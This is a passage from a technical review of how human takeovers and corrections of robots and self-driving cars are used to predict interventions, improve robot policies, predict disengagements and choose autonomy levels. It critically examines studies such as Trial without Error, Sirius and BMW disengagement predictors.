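To measure how well the robot was doing, the researchers trained an expert policy for each task, along with a function Q* that scores an action in a given state. The robot was rewarded only for finishing the task, so the score roughly reflects how soon it could finish:

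Q*(s, a) ≈ γⁿ

Here n is the number of steps to the goal after action a, and γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, an action scores 0.82 if it leads to success in 20 steps and 0.67 if it leads to success in 40.

The robot's actions scored about the same relative to the best available action whether or not the person took over. But the value of the robot's position had usually stopped rising or begun to fall before a takeover. The researchers found this pattern for every participant and task, and concluded that people respond more to stalled progress than to a single bad action.

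The paper describes participants as intervening when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making too little progress. If they were also instructed to do this, the result may partly reflect the instruction. A safety driver told to prevent collisions, for example, might take over from a car that was making good progress along its route but was about to hit a pedestrian.

The participants' corrections were often weak. Depending on the participant, the human action had a higher Q* than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. People may still have been right to take over in the remaining 30 to 48 percent, because Q* is the value of an action if the expert policy is in control afterwards.

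Suppose the robot has jammed its gripper against the edge of a bin. After the robot's next push, the expert could free the gripper and finish in 20 steps. After the person's first move, the expert would need 25 steps. Q* is therefore higher for the robot's action. But the expert isn't there, and the robot would keep pushing without ever finishing, while the person gets the object into the bin in 60 steps. The takeover was justified even though the person's correction has a lower Q*.

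A correction can also improve on what the robot would have done when taking over was hardly worthwhile, for example if it lets the robot finish in 20 steps instead of 21. A CAS therefore shouldn't relabel an override as a mistake just because the correction was poor, because the override is evidence about leaving the robot in control, while the correction is mostly evidence about how well the person can operate it.

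The same assumption weakens the evidence against models based on the current state. One bad action does little harm if an expert takes over immediately afterwards, so Q* may be nearly the same for a robot that is about to recover and one that will stay stuck. A person could look at the jammed gripper, judge that the robot won't free it, and take over without considering the previous few seconds. The study shows that stalled progress is a useful warning sign, but not that people need to remember the stall.

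The corrections were also imperfect by other measures. On average, the robot took 3.16 times as long to reach the goal after a human correction as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for full human demonstrations. This ratio can exaggerate small delays near the goal, where needing 8 steps instead of 2 gives a ratio of 4. But according to the expert's value function, 30.1 percent of takeovers left the robot further from success than when they began. Some low scores may reflect a different but workable approach, such as gripping an object from the other side.

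The progress-based intervention model described earlier was built from these data. Its flags were correct 17.5 percent of the time, about twice the 8.4 percent for random guesses made at the human intervention rate. This is a modest result for predicting an individual response.

The model did better at predicting which training methods would work with people. Four participants supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and the model's ranking of the methods matched the ranking from the participants' results. A random ranking would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching exactly. But two of the methods hardly learned anything, so their order may not mean much. A model could also rank the methods correctly while being wrong about when many of the interventions happen.

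### Programs that learn when to intervene

Researchers were training programs to imitate human interventions before the first CAS paper. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person supervised a program that was learning to play Atari games. After four hours of human oversight, a second program imitated the person's decisions about when to intervene. When the catastrophes were simple, the second program prevented all of them without harming the first program's learning.

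The researchers concluded that their method wouldn't scale to harder environments because people would have to supervise for too long. For example, if a dangerous situation comes up once in 10,000 actions and the imitator needs 100 examples of it, someone would have to watch for about 28 hours at ten actions per second.

Saunders and colleagues' method predicts the human response, as a CAS does, but its imitator replaces the person. A CAS that expects an override may instead ask for approval or hand over control. If the imitator misses a dangerous action after the person has left, nobody is there to stop the action or label it correctly.

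*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a related approach in which a learned agent takes over most of the supervisor's work. The agent decides when to intervene, which corrective action to take and when to return control, but a person can still take over if safety requires it. A CAS that stored the agent's interventions as overrides would learn the agent's responses rather than the person's. The person's silence would also be harder to interpret, because the agent might have corrected a problem before the person needed to act.

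### Takeovers that improve the robot's actions

Many studies use interventions to teach the robot what to do next time. For example, Cai and colleagues' preference-learning method applies a correction to predicted future states. In their test with real human control, a person supervised a car in the MetaDrive driving simulator. The screen showed the car's predicted path for the next second, and the person could take over with a game controller.

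After 10,000 steps, the car completed 76 percent of its test drives without help. A person was in control for 29 percent of the training steps. Proxy Value Propagation, the next-best method in that comparison, reached 46 percent, with the person in control for 49 percent of the steps. Plain imitation of 20,000 steps of human driving produced no successful test drives, although the person who provided the driving succeeded 95 percent of the time.

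The researchers also ran tests with a program in place of the person. In the driving tests, the program took over whenever the predicted path included a crash, left the road or was too slow. The car reached an 81 percent success rate with about 1,800 steps of expert control, compared with 76 percent and 2,900 steps with the real person. Testing with a simulated expert therefore underestimated the human effort by more than a third in this task. The two robot-arm tasks used only simulated experts, so their results may underestimate it too.

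Counting the steps under human control also leaves out the effort of watching. In the driving test, the person had to check the predicted path even when the car needed no help. The results are averages over five training runs per method, and the variation between those runs doesn't show how much the results would vary between supervisors.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on physical robots. An operator wears a headset that shows the robot arm's planned movement in the room and takes over if the plan looks wrong. The system keeps producing new plans during the takeover and learns to prefer the operator's movements to the plans they rejected. The four tasks were picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer.

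With five episodes of corrections per condition, the new method averaged a 70.3 percent success rate on one type of robot policy, compared with 44.0 percent for HG-DAgger, which imitates corrections. On a larger pretrained policy, the rates were 76.9 and 57.8 percent. But these comparisons changed two things at once. The new method used corrections that people made after seeing the robot's plan, while HG-DAgger's were made without that preview. The new method also learned from the rejected plans, which HG-DAgger ignored.

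The researchers separated the two changes in a further experiment. The table shows the average success rates over the four tasks, calculated from their results:

| Training method | Corrections without preview | Corrections with preview | Mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the correction | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preferring the correction to the rejected plan | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Each average comes from 100 attempts, so its standard error is around 5 percentage points in most conditions. The preview alone made no clear difference when the robot imitated the corrections. Combining the preview with preference learning helped a lot, but imitating a mixture of corrections worked about as well. The experiment therefore supports the full method over imitation with ordinary corrections, but it doesn't show that people always provide better training data when they intervene early.

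The 12 percent result is a reason not to treat all takeovers alike. The mixture contained two episodes with the preview and three without it, and the preference method did much worse with the mixture than with either kind alone. A CAS should record whether the operator could see the robot's plan, just as it records the level of autonomy, because the same operator might respond at different times and for different reasons with and without the preview.

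The preview did seem to reduce unnecessary recovery movements, such as a robot acting as if it had dropped something when nothing had gone wrong. Robots that imitated corrections made without a preview made 214 of these movements in 120 successful episodes, compared with 21 for robots that imitated corrections made after one. Corrections made after a preview came earlier, so they probably contained fewer examples of people repairing a mistake for the robots to learn from.

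The method also infers feedback from the length of a takeover. The robot produces a new plan every half second. While the person stays in control, the system treats each new plan as rejected, except for the last one before the person lets go. A two-second takeover could therefore produce three rejected plans and one accepted plan. If the operator reacts half a second late, the system may label an acceptable plan as rejected. Slow reactions therefore add another kind of label noise, though this doesn't necessarily ruin the training.

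Early takeovers also provide less information about outcomes for a competence model, because stopping a plan before it begins is close to refusing approval. Jiang and colleagues can still use the person's movement as a demonstration, but there is no failed attempt to show whether the robot needed supervision.

### Monitors and driving disengagements

Some robots use intervention data to predict failures. Sirius, a 2023 system that Teegavarapu and colleagues used as a baseline, trains a robot to imitate a weighted mixture of its own actions and human corrections. Later work on this approach added a runtime monitor meant to predict failures and call a person to help. Calling for help changes who is in control, so this comes closer than imitation alone to choosing a level of autonomy. But the monitor predicts failures rather than interventions, and a person might intervene for other reasons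 or not notice a failure.

The largest relevant data sets for self-driving cars contain disengagements, moments when automated driving stops and a person has to take control. In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) trained a program to predict disengagements from up to ten seconds of earlier sensor data. The program treats the car as a black box, so it needs no information about how the driving software works.

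A later version of the program used the car's planned paths. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* describes training it on more than 2,600 disengagements from over six months of BMW test drives. In an analysis comparing detections with false alarms, it beat earlier predictors that used similarly simple data by more than 3 percent. The researchers later combined predictors based on the car's state, its planned paths and camera images. The separate predictors were 78.8, 79.6 and 85.1 percent accurate, and the combination reached 89.1 percent, with warnings as early as seven seconds before the disengagement.

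Such figures can make the warnings seem more accurate than they would be in ordinary driving. According to Tech Briefs, a technology magazine, one evaluation covered 14 hours of driving and about 2,500 interventions, and the program had over 85 percent accuracy and a 20 percent false-positive rate. That would be one intervention every 20 seconds, so the 14 hours probably consisted of selected excerpts. If half of the excerpts led to a disengagement, the program would have detected about 90 percent of the disengagements.

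Suppose a car in normal driving has one disengagement per hour and checks every seven-second stretch separately. With the same error rates, it would give about 103 false warnings per hour, and fewer than 1 percent of all warnings would precede a disengagement. Requiring several warnings in a row or raising the threshold would reduce false warnings, but the car would then miss more disengagements or warn the driver later.

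*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* counts both automatic safety triggers and human interventions as disengagements. A program that predicts disengagements could therefore do well by learning when the safety system will stop the car, without learning much about the driver. A feedback profile should record the two separately, since only human interventions show how the operator responded.

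Human takeovers may still make up most of the data. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an earlier analysis in which test drivers initiated 80 percent of disengagements because they were uncomfortable with a manoeuvre or didn't trust the car enough. It also cites a study that found one accident per 178 disengagements. Some of the other 177 may have prevented an accident, so the ratio doesn't show how many were unnecessary.

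Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that better automation probably makes safety drivers less able to intervene when necessary. A model could therefore accurately predict a fall in disengagements and still be a poor guide to when the driver can stop watching.

The same caution applies to data from a whole fleet. The Technical University of Munich explains in a press release, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, that every car can learn from all the critical situations the fleet records. Sharing this data helps with rare situations, but it pools the test drivers' responses, and evidence from the two drivers of the CAS prototype suggests that the average may not describe either person well. Professional test drivers may also intervene earlier than ordinary car owners,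 or at different moments.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a useful test for more complicated monitors. The test starts with the best predictor that uses only observable information, such as the car's state and planned path, and then adds the driving system's internal data. If the predictions don't improve, the internal data adds nothing new. A CAS study could do the same with the operator's identity or recent responses, to see whether they improve predictions of overrides when the model already includes data about the road and the car.

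### From prediction to a level of autonomy

These studies use human responses to predict how an operator will respond, improve the robot's actions or choose a level of autonomy. The same recorded takeovers can serve all three purposes, but each purpose needs its own test.

| Design | Predicts the human response | Improves the robot's actions | Chooses a level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teegavarapu and colleagues' intervention model | Yes, the timing | No | No |
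| Teegavarapu and colleagues' training method | No | Yes | No |
| Saunders and colleagues' imitator | Yes | Blocks dangerous actions during training | No |
| Cai and colleagues' preference learning | No | Yes | No |
| Jiang and colleagues' early correction | No | Yes | No |
| Sirius-style runtime monitor | No, it predicts failure | Provides data for later training | Only whether to ask for help |
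| Kuhn and colleagues' disengagement predictors | Partly, mixed with automatic stops | No | No |
| Basich and colleagues' CAS | Yes, tested with simulated operators | No | Yes, tested with simulated operators |

In tests on real robots, Teegavarapu and colleagues' training method achieved success rates 10 to 50 percent higher than the baselines and needed less human intervention. On one difficult task, putting a bottle in the side pocket of a bag, it succeeded in half of its attempts while the baseline never did, and it needed 17 takeovers during training compared with 36. This is good evidence that the robot learned better actions, but the method did not give it an estimate of when to ask for approval or work unsupervised.

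A competence model can become wrong when the robot's actions improve. Suppose training reduces the share of unacceptable attempts from 30 to 10 percent. For the operator in the first worked example of operator error, the override rate would fall from 28 to 16 percent. If handing over carries a penalty of only 3 units, as it might with the operator standing at the door, supervision now has the lower penalty, but a robot that relied on the old rate would still hand over.

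Even when predictions are accurate, the appropriate level of autonomy depends on how quickly a person can respond. A car that reliably gives seven seconds' warning might ask its driver to take over, but a remote operator who needs 20 seconds to respond couldn't help in time. The car would then have to stop or choose another route.

Basich and colleagues' published tests don't include a field trial of a complete CAS, in which real operators would respond during everyday work while the system learned their feedback profiles, requested new permissions and changed its level of autonomy. The small TurtleBot3 trial in 2021 showed that a physical robot could add a missing feature and change its route. The 2022 paper evaluates the full learning system in simulation and describes its work on the car as preliminary internal testing. The car tests gave the researchers a practical reason to let a CAS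 add features, because the drivers seemed to use some that the initial model lacked. But they didn't test whether the system would find the right level of autonomy for either driver, so the overrides from the prototype can't substitute for a field trial. A later or unpublished field trial may exist.
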